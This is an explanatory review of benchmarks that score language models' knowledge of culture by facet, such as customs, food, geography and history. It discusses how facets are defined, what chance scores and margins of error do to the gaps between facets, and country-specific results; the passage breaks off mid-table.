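# How well language models know customs, food, architecture and geography: what cultural benchmarks show

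## What a cultural facet is and how models are scored on it

A cultural benchmark is a set of questions about how people live in particular places, with accepted answers that people from those places have usually written or checked. Researchers put the questions to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and count how many it gets right. Many benchmarks split this total into separate scores for food, festivals, manners, landmarks and so on. A facet is a part of culture with its own score, though researchers also call it a domain, aspect, topic or category.

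Two items (an item is one question with its accepted answer or answers) show how different facets can be. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes an item on how a diner in a Hong Kong restaurant signals that the teapot needs more water. The options are removing the lid, raising the cup, leaving the pot empty on the table or pointing at it. This item is about a social custom, an expected way of behaving in a community. *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) includes an item on how many provinces in a given set are smaller in area than a named province. That is factual geography, meaning checkable facts about places, such as capitals, provinces, rivers and landmarks.

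Models are often said to find customs harder than geography, which is plausible because reference works list the areas of provinces, while few people write down customs such as what to do with a teapot lid. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety and cultural sensitivity in ten countries, makes a typical version of this claim when it calls taboos and gift-giving "universally the hardest category". But its other five categories are public conduct, funerals, food and hospitality, forms of address, and local laws. Most of these are also customs and none is geography, so the ranking can't settle whether customs are harder than geography.

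### How benchmarks divide culture into facets

There is no standard list of facets, and the lists in use come about in quite different ways.

Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, chose six categories in advance. They asked at least two people from each country for 10 to 15 questions per category, then removed duplicates and questions that fit only one country. That left 500 questions: 105 on food, 92 on holidays, celebrations and leisure, 88 on sports, 84 on education, 68 on work life and 63 on family. Neither customs nor geography has its own category. Customs come up in other categories, for instance in a question about which holiday brings the whole family together. Geography hardly comes up, because the researchers told the question writers to avoid factual questions as much as possible.

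Chiu and colleagues started without a list of topics and let contributors write about whatever struck them in daily life. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then assigned each of the 1,696 questions to exactly one of 17 topics. Four of these are grouped as Social Etiquette: greeting, dining, gifts, and visiting and punctuality. Many customs fall under other topics. How Moroccans show respect to their grandparents is an example question for Family. What Vietnamese grandparents give their grandchildren at Lunar New Year is under Celebrations, though there is a topic for gifts. Eating with the hands in India is under Food, although the Hong Kong teapot question is under Dining.

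Elsetohy and colleagues wrote 100 question templates with blanks that local people fill in for each of 20 countries. Each template is tagged with one or more of 22 aspects. Social Customs is one aspect, and its sample template is a question about which action is taboo in a given situation. Funeral rites, superstitions and what to call one's relatives belong to other aspects.

| Benchmark | Facets | How an item gets its facet | Where customs are | Where geography is |
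|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | 6 | Writers work to a fixed category | Scattered over family, holidays and work life | Nowhere |
| CulturalBench | 17 | A language model picks one topic afterwards | Mainly greeting, dining, gifts, visiting | Nowhere; the nearest topic is means of transport |
| Macaron | 22 | The template's tags, sometimes several | Social Customs, with funerals and superstitions elsewhere | Cities and Landmarks |

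A question about how long a family mourns belongs to Death and Funerals in Macaron. In CulturalBench, GPT-4o could label it Family or Religion, and in BLEnD it would have to be classed as a family question. A "customs" score therefore measures table manners and punctuality in one benchmark and taboos in another, so two such scores can disagree without either being wrong. Macaron also allows multiple tags, and an item with two tags counts towards both aspects, which pulls their scores together.

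### Geography and region

A question's region is separate from its facet. For example, Chiu and colleagues ask when a guest should arrive at a birthday party in Peru. The region is Peru, and the facet is visiting and punctuality. Their benchmark has no geography topic, but it scores regions such as South America and East Asia separately. It doesn't test whether a model can place Lima on a map, so a low score for South America means only that the model knows less about life there.

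The effects of region and facet can still be hard to separate. Because contributors to CulturalBench chose their own subjects, food makes up 38.9% of the Italian questions and religion 23.8% of the Israeli ones. A model that knows Italy well therefore gets a higher food score. BLEnD's short-answer questions and Macaron's templates largely avoid this problem because every country gets nearly the same questions.

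### Question formats and what guessing is worth

The multiple-choice questions in all three benchmarks have four options, so blind guessing gets 25%. A model can score higher without knowing the culture if the wrong options are easy to rule out. Myung and colleagues take their wrong options from other countries' answers to the same question, so a model can sometimes find the right answer by eliminating options that sound foreign. Elsetohy and colleagues told their writers to make the wrong options plausible within the same culture. Chiu and colleagues tested a shortcut that scored 40.4% by ignoring the question and choosing the option closest to the country's name in an embedding, a numerical representation of meaning.

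A true/false item has a chance score of 50%, and a model can reach that without knowing anything by always answering "true". Stricter scoring requires a model to judge several related statements correctly. Elsetohy and colleagues make one true and one false statement from each multiple-choice item and also report how often a model gets both right. Random guessing scores 25% on this measure, and always answering "true" scores zero. Chiu and colleagues turn each of the four options into a separate true/false judgement and give credit only if all four are right, which lowers the chance score to 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

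These floors matter for the facet gap, the difference between a model's scores on two facets of the same benchmark. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers about customs and 60% of those about geography, and guesses blindly at the rest:

| Format | Chance score | Customs | Geography | Facet gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | near 0% | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Four true/false judgements, all right | 6.25% | 44% | 63% | 19 points |
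| Four-option multiple choice | 25% | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| Single true/false | 50% | 70% | 80% | 10 points |

The same difference in knowledge produces half as large a score gap in a true/false test as in a short-answer one, so it is a mistake to compare gaps between facets across benchmarks without adjusting for the test format.

In a short-answer question the model answers in its own words, so guessing rarely helps. Myung and colleagues have five local people answer each question, with up to three answers each. Software reduces the words to their base forms, and the model's reply is correct if it contains any of the locals' answers. A facet is therefore easier to score well on when its questions have more accepted answers. The American food questions have about 4.9 on average and the education questions about 3.9. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that a good answer is sometimes marked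 wrong because nobody listed its wording.

The alternative to matching is a judge model, a second language model that compares the reply with the accepted answer to check whether they agree. It handles paraphrase better than matching does but makes its own mistakes. If it applies a looser standard to the description of a ritual than to the name of a river, that difference becomes part of the gap in scores between facets.

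Many papers also give a human baseline, the score that local people get. For CulturalBench it is 92.4%, largely because Chiu and colleagues kept only questions on which at least four of five local people agreed. Elsetohy and colleagues had three local people answer every item, and all three chose the same option on 90.9% of items on average. Myung and colleagues, whose questions are open-ended and were not filtered for agreement, found that the most popular answer to a question got 3.16 votes out of five. A model that scores 60% may therefore be far below locals on one benchmark and close to them on another. An overall baseline also doesn't show whether locals find customs harder than food.

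### How precise a facet score is

Splitting a benchmark into facets leaves each one with few items, and a score on few items is imprecise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from all the questions that somebody might have written. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* items right, the standard error, the typical distance between its score and the score it would get on that whole imaginary pool, is

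SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way.

Take *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of 1,064 items that models answer freely in the local language. It has 186 items on social norms and customs. A model that gets half of them right has a standard error of √(0.25/186), or 3.7 points, so the interval is about 7 points either way. The facet for history and collective memory has 261 items, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points at the same score. The two facets have no items in common, so their errors add up as squares: √(3.7² + 3.1²) is 4.8 points, and the interval on the difference is about 9 points either way. A model with 47% on customs and 53% on history has not shown that it knows less about customs. For a gap of 5 points to clear the interval, each facet would need roughly 770 items. (All this applies to the plain share of correct answers. MSQA ranks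 models by a different score, which also penalises excessive abstention.)

Few benchmarks come near that size. CulturalBench averages 100 items per topic, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way for a topic scored at 50%, and about 14 points for the difference between two such topics. Its 17 topics also form 136 pairs, and even if all the topics were equally hard, about seven pairs would be expected to show a statistically significant difference by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes standard corrections for this problem when many pairs of models are compared, and comparisons between facets need them too.

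Can researchers get around the shortage of items by collecting more answers? One way is to ask each question several times. *MSQA* has five runs per model, or 930 answers on customs, and putting 930 into the formula shrinks the interval to 3 points. This is wrong, because there are still only 186 questions. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from which questions are in the test and a part that comes from the randomness of the model's answers:

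Var(score) = (Var(*x*) + E[σ²])/*n*

Here *x* is the model's long-run average on a question and σ² is the variance of its answers to that question. Repeated runs reduce only σ². In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, five runs would reduce the 7 points to about 5, and no number of runs would reduce them below 4. Models that give the same answer every time gain even less. Chiu and colleagues found GPT-4o more than 90% confident in about 92% of its true/false judgements, so it would mostly give the same answers if asked again.

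Adding models has the same weakness. MSQA covers 21 models, but all of them answered the same 186 items, so 21 low scores on customs are not 21 separate confirmations that customs are hard. If the item writers happened to choose unusually obscure customs, every model's score drops, and averaging over models doesn't remove that error. How much of it remains depends on how strongly the models' item scores are correlated. If the correlation between any two models is 0.5, a value Miller also uses for illustration, 21 models reduce the variance about as much as two uncorrelated models would. The interval on the difference between customs and history then narrows from 9.4 points with one model to 6.8 with 21, and would still be 6.6 with infinitely many.

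When two models answer the same items, the effect of which items happened to be chosen largely cancels out of the comparison. It doesn't cancel out of the difference between a model's customs and history scores, because those scores come from different questions.

The number of items sometimes overstates how much independent evidence a benchmark provides. BLEnD's multiple-choice version has 2,135 items on Iranian holidays, drawn from at most 92 questions, because Myung and colleagues make a new item from every combination of three wrong options. For a model that scores 50%, the confidence interval is 2 points either way if all 2,135 items are treated as independent, and 10 points if only the 92 questions are. The right figure is somewhere between, and closer to 10 if the model tends to get all versions of a question right or all of them wrong. Macaron has a milder form of this problem because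 it fills in the same template for 20 countries.

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between scores on related items. For a mathematics test of 250 questions, each in ten languages, Miller found it to be 1.88 times as large as the simple formula gives. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to many models at once by giving each cluster of items its own random effect, which all the models share, so adding models does not increase the number of clusters. Mistakes of this general sort seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

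All of these calculations assume that questions are drawn at random, but benchmark writers don't choose them that way. Chiu and colleagues had contributors test their questions against an AI model and offered them ways to make the questions harder. *MSQA* deliberately mixes easy, medium and hard questions. If hard questions are more common in one facet than in another, that alone lowers the facet's score, and the interval around the score doesn't account for this.

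## Text benchmarks that cover many countries

Benchmarks that span many countries usually score either customs or geography, but Macaron scores both. With the others, readers can compare customs with beliefs or history, and places with dates, so these benchmarks test only parts of the common claim about customs and geography.

### Food and holidays against work and school

Myung and colleagues built BLEnD in 2024 to test knowledge of everyday life. It has 500 questions, such as what spectators most often eat in sports stadiums, and uses the same ones for all 16 countries or regions. Five local people in each place supplied the answers, and questions that three or more of them could not answer did not count. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once in the role of a local explaining the culture to a foreigner, and its score is the average of the two. The 16 models tested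 included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The models did best on work life and education, and worst on food and on holidays, celebrations and leisure. Myung and colleagues tested this split with a one-way analysis of variance, which checks whether group averages differ by more than chance would produce, and a Tukey test, which compares all 15 pairs of the six categories and corrects for the number of comparisons. The difference between the two strong categories and the two weak ones was significant at the 5% level. However, all the models answered the same questions, so the result is only weak evidence of how models would do on new questions about food or education.

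The explanation they suggest is that food and leisure are more subjective. Agreement among the locals was modest, at 63% on average. If subjectivity explains the models' scores, locals should agree least in the categories where models do worst. Their answers can be broken down by category and averaged over the 16 places:

| Category | Votes for the top answer, out of 5 | Accepted answers per question | Locals with no answer, per question | Models' results |
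|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 3.30 | 3.2 | 1.4 | In neither group |
| Education | 3.26 | 3.3 | 0.6 | Among the best |
| Work life | 3.15 | 3.5 | 0.9 | Among the best |
| Holidays, celebrations and leisure | 3.12 | 3.4 | 1.3 | Among the worst |
| Family | 3.09 | 3.4 | 1.1 | In neither group |
| Food | 3.02 | 4.2 | 0.8 | Among the worst |

The explanation fits food and education well, but not work life and holidays. Locals agree about equally on those last two topics, yet models do well on one and badly on the other. Sports has the highest agreement but isn't one of the models' best categories. Some work questions are also clearly subjective. When asked about the most important perk that employers in Spain offer, two people said social security, and others said salary or free time.

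Holiday questions may instead be hard because many locals don't know the answers either. On average, 1.3 people per question had no answer, about twice as many as for education. Myung and colleagues think this is because some countries don't celebrate the holidays in question. GPT-4 sometimes answered such questions anyway. For Halloween in Algeria, it named an old tradition and a sweet, both unrelated to the holiday. For food questions, most people have an answer, but their answers differ.

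Models score poorly on food questions, even though these have the most accepted answers and so should be easier to get right. Either the models know even less about food than their scores suggest, or five people can't list every answer a local would accept.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. Reviewers from each country looked at 120 of GPT-4's answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. They gave full credit to answers that applied to people there in general and half credit to those that applied only in some contexts. These answers earned 82.5% of the possible credit for the United Kingdom, 27.9% for Ethiopia and about 52% on average over the 16 places. The review isn't split by category, but this scoring problem probably lowers scores more for food, where many answers are possible, than for education.

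GPT-4 also made mistakes about food, often by naming a famous dish. It frequently answered food questions about West Java with seblak, a well-known dish from the region, and it suggested couscous as common picnic food in Algeria. The reviewers called 48% of the Ethiopian answers stereotypical, and across all countries, most of the questions that led to stereotypical answers were about food or festivals. Dishes like these are well documented, so the problem is mainly that writing about a country's food describes its specialities rather than everyday meals.

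All of these differences between categories are small beside the differences between countries. The models averaged 79.2% on questions about the United States and 12.2% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. (Myung (2025), in *Constructing a Cross-Cultural and Multilingual Benchmark for LLMs on Everyday Cultural Knowledge*, presents the same benchmark as a master's thesis, so the two shouldn't be counted as separate evidence.)

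### Customs among documented facts

*MSQA*, from July 2026, largely removes subjectivity by design. Native speakers wrote its 1,064 items in 11 languages from local sources. Each item has a single short answer that doesn't change over time and at least one supporting source. *MSQA* tests 21 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

The items fall into five dimensions. One of these, social norms and customs, covers festival rituals, table manners, unwritten rules of daily life, weddings and funerals, gestures and traditional games. Because every answer needs a source, these items test documented facts about customs, whereas BLEnD's questions are about what most people do. A person could have excellent manners without knowing some of these facts. For example, one item, in Malay, is about how many times the gong sounds at the end of a Murut Kolor funeral for a man, and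 how many times for a woman.

*MSQA* ranks models by an F-score, which takes into account how often a model declines to answer. Let *c* be the share of all items that a model gets right and *a* the share on which it gives no definite answer. The share correct among its attempts is then *c*/(1 − *a*), and the F-score is the harmonic mean of the two shares, which simplifies to

F = 2*c*/(2 − *a*)

Claude Opus 4.7 gets 39.5% of the items right and 21.7% wrong, and declines to answer the other 38.8%. It is therefore right in 64.5% of its attempts (39.5/61.2), and its F-score, the harmonic mean of 39.5 and 64.5, is 49.0. GPT-5.2 gets more items right, 44.5%, but its F-score is only 45.4 because it almost always answers and its guesses are usually wrong.

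Most models behave like GPT-5.2. Apart from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, no model declines more than about 10% of the items, and for those 19 models the F-score is at most 1.5 points above the plain share of correct answers. The F-scores for the five dimensions can therefore be read almost as percentages correct. Averaged over all 21 models, they are:

| Dimension | Items | Average F-score | Models that do best on it | Models that do worst on it |
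|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, values and knowledge systems | 189 | 47.0 | 13 | 0 |
| Language and communication | 220 | 45.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Social norms and customs | 186 | 42.9 | 1 | 2 |
| History and collective memory | 261 | 41.8 | 1 | 9 |
| Cultural products and symbols | 208 | 41.2 | 0 | 11 |

(Gemini 2.5 Flash ties for worst on history and cultural products, so it appears twice in the last column.)

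Customs rank third of the five dimensions. They are the weakest dimension for only Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Next, and the strongest for Doubao 2.0 Lite. The lowest-ranked dimension, cultural products, includes national dishes, brands, crafts, textiles, musical genres and internet slang, which are mostly easier to name and look up than a rule of behaviour.

The order is uncertain, however. The largest gap is 5.8 points, and with this number of items the margin of error is about 7 points if the models' item scores have a correlation of 0.5. The error estimates in *MSQA* itself would give a margin of around 6 points. That would make the gap between beliefs and cultural products borderline, but customs would still be indistinguishable from each of the other four dimensions. The item writers also revised or replaced many questions that were easy for test models, which tends to reduce differences between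 dimensions.

Two models with similar totals can have quite different profiles. GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Pro (high setting) have overall F-scores of 45.4 and 44.3:

| Dimension | GPT-5.2 | Doubao 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Language and communication | 52.5 | 43.6 |
| Cultural products and symbols | 46.7 | 38.9 |
| Beliefs, values and knowledge systems | 44.3 | 48.5 |
| Social norms and customs | 43.0 | 45.6 |
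| History and collective memory | 40.7 | 45.1 |

Cultural products are one model's second-best category and customs its fourth, while the other model does worst on cultural products and second best on customs. Both models answered the same items, so an unlucky choice of questions is a poor explanation for the contrast. The order of categories also seems to be related to the developer. All three GPT models do best on language and worst on history, and all five ByteDance models do worst on cultural products. If customs were inherently hard, the order would probably vary less between developers.

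Some of the differences between dimensions may come from language. Each language in *MSQA* has its own questions, and the mix of dimensions differs between languages. The average F-score across the 21 models is 54 for the Portuguese items and 27 for the Japanese ones, a gap more than four times the largest gap between dimensions. A model that is weak in Japanese will therefore look weak in dimensions with many Japanese items.

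*MSQA* attributes the low Japanese scores partly to a larger share of difficult items on history and belief systems, yet beliefs are the easiest dimension overall. Both could be true if beliefs are easy in most languages and the Japanese items lower the average. The true lead of beliefs over customs would then be larger than 4 points. Testing this would require comparing dimensions within each language, which would be very imprecise with about 17 customs items per language.

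Errors are spread across the dimensions about as they would be if all the dimensions were similarly hard. Mistaken practices, beliefs or symbols account for 47.3% of wrong answers, but this doesn't show that customs are harder, because the three of the five dimensions that roughly correspond to them hold 55% of the items. Historical confusion accounts for 21.1% of wrong answers, and history has 25% of the items. Local terms and idioms account for 19.0%, and language has 21% of the items.

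### Translation, web search and sources in English

Models may score low because they learn mostly from English text and the answers exist only in other languages. *MSQA* searched for direct English evidence for each of the 913 non-English items and found it for 43 (4.7%). The search may have missed some English sources, but its results make it unlikely that models could answer most items by recalling an English web page.

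A second check compares answers in the original language with answers to the same questions in English translation, each with and without retrieval, which means giving the model search results to read before it answers:

| Setting | Score |
|---|---|
| Original language | 21.1 |
| English translation | 25.5 |
| Original language with web search | 25.9 |
| English translation with web search | 25.8 |

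Translating questions into English helps about as much as web search, and combining the two helps no more than either alone. Few items have direct evidence in English, so the gain from translation probably comes from models handling English questions better, not from having read the answer in English.

The benefit of search also depends on the model. GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 gets 39.0% right in the main results, so the search experiment must have used harder items or different scoring, and the two sets of figures can't be compared. *MSQA* suggests that the gains are small because search engines index many local sources poorly and models sometimes fail to use the evidence they are given. The experiment used one search system and left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, for technical reasons.

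Training on local text may matter more, but the evidence is weak. CroissantLLM, a small model focused on French, scored 13.1% on the 84 French items, while Qwen3-1.7B, a general multilingual model of about the same size, scored 3.6%. Those scores represent only 11 and 3 correct answers, and the models differ in many ways besides their share of French text.

Models' reported confidence also seems to be a poor guide to which items they are likely to get wrong. Most models are right only 20 to 50% of the time when they report more than 90% confidence. Sampling up to 32 answers per question often produces a correct one, but also wrong ones, so the models don't give the correct answer reliably.

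The scoring looks sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the answers and was also one of the models tested, which might have biased the scores in its favour, but human reviewers agreed with 98% of its verdicts on 600 answers, and with the same share of its verdicts on its own answers. However, none of these checks is broken down by dimension. They show that cultural facts in general are hard to reach through translation or search, but not whether this is more true of customs than of history or beliefs.

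### Places against dates

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) introduces XNationQA, a multiple-choice benchmark that includes geography and is built from Wikipedia and the database Wikidata. For nine countries, it covers where World Heritage sites and national parks are, when wars began and when national leaders were born. Each of the 1,760 sites, parks, wars and leaders has a question in four wordings and seven languages, which makes 49,280 questions in all. The benchmark has no questions on customs.

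GPT-4 knew places better than dates by a wide margin:

| Facet | GPT-4, all seven languages | GPT-4, English only | Average of eight models, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monuments (location) | 89.9% | 96.1% | 57.9% |
| National parks (location) | 84.8% | 97.3% | 51.1% |
| Wars (year) | 65.4% | 74.1% | 44.3% |
| Leaders (year of birth) | 55.3% | 62.3% | 38.9% |

If GPT-4 guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 86% of the monuments and 40% of the birth years, a larger gap than the one between its raw scores. Standard reference works contain both kinds of fact, so being written down is not enough to make a kind of fact easy for a model.

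Higher scores on geography than on history may not mean that geography is easier, because the questions differ in form as well as subject. All the geography questions are about where something is, and all the history questions are about a year. The wrong options for a park or monument are three other administrative areas of the same country, drawn at random, while those for a war or a leader are years between 5 and 10 away from the right one. Someone who knows roughly where in China a park is can often rule out two or three provinces, but someone who knows that a leader was born in the 1950s may not be able to rule out any of the years. Names can also reveal a location, as with the World Heritage site called the Historic Centre of Mexico City. A fairer comparison would include questions about when parks opened and where wars began.

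The order of the facets also differs between models. In English, Meta's Llama 3 8B reversed GPT-4's order, scoring 80.3% on leaders, 71.7% on wars, 64.2% on parks and 59.2% on monuments. It scored 88.5% on monuments in German, so ignorance of where the monuments are is very unlikely to explain the low English score. The newer Qwen3 models did best on wars when Tanwar and colleagues averaged over all languages, with 49.1% for the 8B version and 56.2% for the 14B version.

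Some of those averages are hard to interpret because they include scores far below chance. Qwen3-14B got 3.8% of the questions on leaders right in Japanese, where guessing would give 25%. A model that scores this low is most likely not giving its answers in a form that the scoring accepts. In Spanish, all four of Qwen3-14B's scores are well above chance, and its scores by topic follow the same order as those of most other models, with about 77% on parks and monuments, 64% on wars and 59% on leaders.

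GPT-4's scores also depend a good deal on the language of the question. It scores 23 points higher on parks than on wars in English but only 1 point higher in Chinese, where its scores drop to 60.0% on parks and 59.1% on wars. One possible reason the gap shrinks is that a year looks much the same in any language, while the names of parks and provinces need translating. Tanwar and colleagues had GPT-4 translate them, and an unusual translation could make a familiar park hard to recognise.

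Scores again differ more between countries than between facets. GPT-4 correctly dated 94% of the wars for China and 31% for Russia. A benchmark with more Russian wars and fewer Chinese ones would give the same model a lower history score.

Five countries appear in both XNationQA and BLEnD, which allows a rough comparison between these facts and everyday life. When Myung and colleagues tested GPT-4 on BLEnD's four-option questions in English, it scored 94% for the United Kingdom and China, 93% for the United States, 92% for Spain and 88% for Mexico. These scores are only slightly below its English scores on monuments and parks in XNationQA, and far above those on wars and leaders. The wrong options in BLEnD are answers from other countries, which are probably easier to eliminate than a neighbouring province, so everyday life may not really be as easy for GPT-4 as places are. Even so, these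 scores are hard to reconcile with a general rule that models know documented facts well and daily habits badly, at least for large and widely discussed countries.

### Topics from library catalogues

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose facets more systematically in *CultureSynth*, merging five library classification systems, including the Dewey Decimal system, into 12 main topics: social sciences, philosophy and psychology, religion, political science, law, education, language, literature, medicine, applied sciences and technology, arts, and recreation. Customs, which the Dewey system files under social sciences, have no topic of their own. The 12 topics also include no counterpart to Dewey's main class for history and geography.

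A language model then broke these topics into more than a thousand keywords per language on average, retrieved pages from sources such as Wikipedia, and wrote questions and answers from them. This produced 19,360 items in seven languages, of which a balanced, manually verified set of 4,149 is public. That is about 350 items per topic, more than any facet in *MSQA* has.

Writing questions automatically produces some that aren't culturally specific, though. Native speakers checked a sample of 120 items per language and found almost all the answers good, but judged only 84% of the questions to be culturally specific, and only 67% in Korean. A topic such as medicine or technology can therefore include a fair amount of general knowledge, so a high score on it doesn't necessarily show cultural knowledge.

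A bigger obstacle to comparing topics is the scoring. Zhang and colleagues don't count correct answers. A judge model compares each answer with one from a baseline model, Gemma 2 27B, and decides which is better or whether they are about equal. The result is a net win rate:

net win rate = (wins − losses)/number of questions

Suppose a model beats the baseline, Gemma, on 200 of 350 questions about law, loses on 80 and ties on 70. Its net win rate on law is 120/350, or 34%. This could mean that the model is good at law or that Gemma is bad at it. If both models answered law questions badly and medical questions well, the net win rate could be zero for both topics, which would hide the fact that both models found law harder.

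The study mainly uses net win rates to rank the 14 models, and they are suitable for that. ChatGPT-4o came first, followed by Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models with fewer than 3 billion parameters lacked what Zhang and colleagues consider basic cultural competence. The rates can also show that one model is stronger than another on a topic, but not which topic is hardest for the models.

### Easiest and hardest facets

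The easiest and hardest facets depend on which ones a benchmark includes and, for XNationQA, also on the model. Only one of these benchmarks scores customs separately, and customs are not its hardest facet.

| Benchmark | Models | Easiest | Hardest | Customs | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | 16, up to 2024 | Work life and education | Food; holidays, celebrations and leisure | No separate score | No separate score |
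| *MSQA* | 21, mid-2026 | Beliefs (47.0) | Cultural products (41.2), with history close behind (41.8) | Third of five (42.9) | No separate score |
| XNationQA | GPT-4 | Monuments (89.9%) | Leaders' years of birth (55.3%) | No questions | First and second of four |
| XNationQA | Qwen3-14B | Years of wars (56.2%) | Leaders' years of birth (40.0%) | No questions | Second and third of four |
| CultureSynth | 14, up to 2025 | Scores are relative to a baseline model | Scores are relative to a baseline model | No separate topic | No separate topic |

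## Benchmarks of a single country or region

When a benchmark covers many countries, differences between them can affect its facet scores, as the hard Japanese items do in MSQA. A benchmark of one country avoids this. Its questions usually come from people who live there, and it can give separate scores for narrower topics, such as weddings, child-rearing and mourning, or for single provinces.

Models may know some facets of a country's culture better than others, but that ranking may not hold in another country. Indian food, for example, could be hard for models because it varies so much from state to state, which isn't a reason to expect food to be hard everywhere. Even a region that shares a language can be too broad to study as a unit. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) criticises research that treats the Arab world as a single culture. One study it criticises counted quoting films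 as part of Arab culture, although both of the study's examples were in Egyptian Arabic.

Six benchmarks of a single country or region publish results by facet. They date from 2024 and 2025, so how the facets rank by score is now more informative than the scores.

### Customs in India and Saudi Arabia

The largest of the six, *SANSKRITI* (Maji, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), is about India. Forty annotators used Wikipedia, the Times of India and websites on travel, art and customs to write its 21,853 four-option questions, which cover all 28 states and 8 union territories. Each question belongs to one of 16 attributes. Four are about customs and beliefs (rituals, festivals, religion and cultural common sense). The other 12 are art, costume, cuisine, language, traditional medicine, history, famous people, tourism, transport, sports, nightlife, and dance and music. Tourism, festivals and history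 have the most questions, and medicine, transport, sports and nightlife have the fewest.

Maji and colleagues chart the accuracy of 11 models on each attribute without giving the figures, but they report that the models did best on religion, medicine and cultural common sense, and worst on costume, cuisine and art. Cultural common sense, defined as the shared knowledge and social norms of a culture, is the attribute closest to social customs. Tourism, the closest to geography, is in neither group.

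They don't explain this order directly, but they analyse the errors of GPT-4o, the best model, which got 87% right overall. They think it succeeds when a distinctive word points clearly to one context, and fails on regional detail or when the options are too similar. For example, it knew that a pandal at the Durga Puja festival is a temporary structure for worship, but it answered a question about the main livelihood in Ladakh wrongly.

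The type of question may matter as much as the attribute. GPT-4o scored 96% on general knowledge, 93% when asked which country something belongs to, 82% when asked what something is associated with, and 80% when asked to name the Indian state. The answer to every sample country question is India, so a model only needs to recognise that something is Indian. For a costume or a dish, it is natural to ask which state it comes from, which is harder. If costume and cuisine have more questions of that type, models will score lower on them even if they know them as well as the other attributes.

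Language models seem to know customs least well among the aspects of Saudi culture tested. *SaudiCulture* (Ayash, Alhuzali and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 441 questions in eight categories and describes dating customs as the hardest. Jais and FANAR, two models trained mainly on Arabic, got 14% and 17% of these questions right, and GPT-4 got 52%. None of the models knew the name of the tradition in which the groom sees the bride for the first time (alshwfa). Scores were highest on crafts and work, where GPT-4 got 75%, followed by celebrations, which include a question about the name of the family gathering before Ramadan.

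Ayash and colleagues suggest that models do better in more structured areas of culture and worse in more nuanced ones, but celebrations are not obviously more structured than courtship. GPT-4 also scored a fairly good 65% on language and communication, a category that includes customs such as whether a host in the north may eat with the guests.

Part of that score comes from where the questions are set. GPT-4 got 69% of the questions about Saudi Arabia in general right, but only 36% of those about the north. Combining its regional scores with the number of questions from each region gives the score each category would have if only region mattered:

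| Category | Items | GPT-4 | Expected from regions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafts and work | 60 | 75% | 55% |
| Celebrations | 30 | 73% | 58% |
| Language and communication | 42 | 65% | 66% |
| Clothing | 32 | 56% | 56% |
| Dating | 34 | 52% | 56% |

Scores on the language questions are high because 32 of the 42 are general. Chance might explain the 23-point gap between crafts and dating, but region doesn't. The margin of error is about 20 points, and the gap is the widest of several that Ayash and colleagues could have picked out.

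Dating is probably not the hardest category for GPT-4. The model's regional scores imply about 248 correct answers, of which the five categories in the table account for about 130. That leaves about 118 correct answers (49%) for the 243 questions on food (125), entertainment (95) and architecture (23). If the regional and category percentages both cover all 441 questions, GPT-4 must have scored lower on at least one of these three categories than on dating.

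The format of the questions adds more uncertainty, because Ayash and colleagues don't report how the formats are divided among the categories. Almost half of the questions are open-ended, and on common knowledge about the west, GPT-4 scored 54% on open-ended questions and 77% on single-choice ones.

Newer models still do poorly on Saudi culture. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 31 prompts on Saudi dialect and culture. Their average scores ranged from 42.7% to 53.1%. Ambiguous framing was the most common error, at 37.3% of the total, and outright fabrication made up 11.2%. Thirty-one prompts are too few to show much about separate facets of the culture.

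### The same topics in Indonesia and the Arab world

Two benchmarks allow a fairly direct check on whether the order of facets carries over between regions. Mahendra, Baldwin and colleagues (2024), in *IndoCulture*, had two residents of each of 11 Indonesian provinces write short situations with three possible continuations, only one of which fits local culture. Sadallah, Tonga and colleagues (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning in Arab Culture*, adapted the method and most of the topics to build ArabCulture, a benchmark covering 13 Arab countries.

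In both IndoCulture and ArabCulture, a second local person answered every item, and the researchers discarded those that this person got wrong, so the human score of 100% is a result of the selection. Each writer had a quota for every topic, so all places contribute a similar mix of topics, and differences between places largely cancel out when topics are compared. IndoCulture has 2,429 items, with quotas ranging from 5 items per writer on traditional games to 22 on food. ArabCulture has 3,482 items, ranging from 107 on agriculture to 724 on food.

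Both benchmarks also mark which items are specific to one province or country. These are the scores for the ten topics they have in common, with GPT-4 answering the Indonesian items and GPT-4o the Arab ones:

| Topic | Indonesia, one province | Indonesia, wider | Arab world, one country | Arab world, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.7% | 92.4% |
| Holidays | 78.6% | 91.5% | 89.2% | 94.4% |
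| Food | 77.3% | 73.3% | 87.0% | 90.4% |
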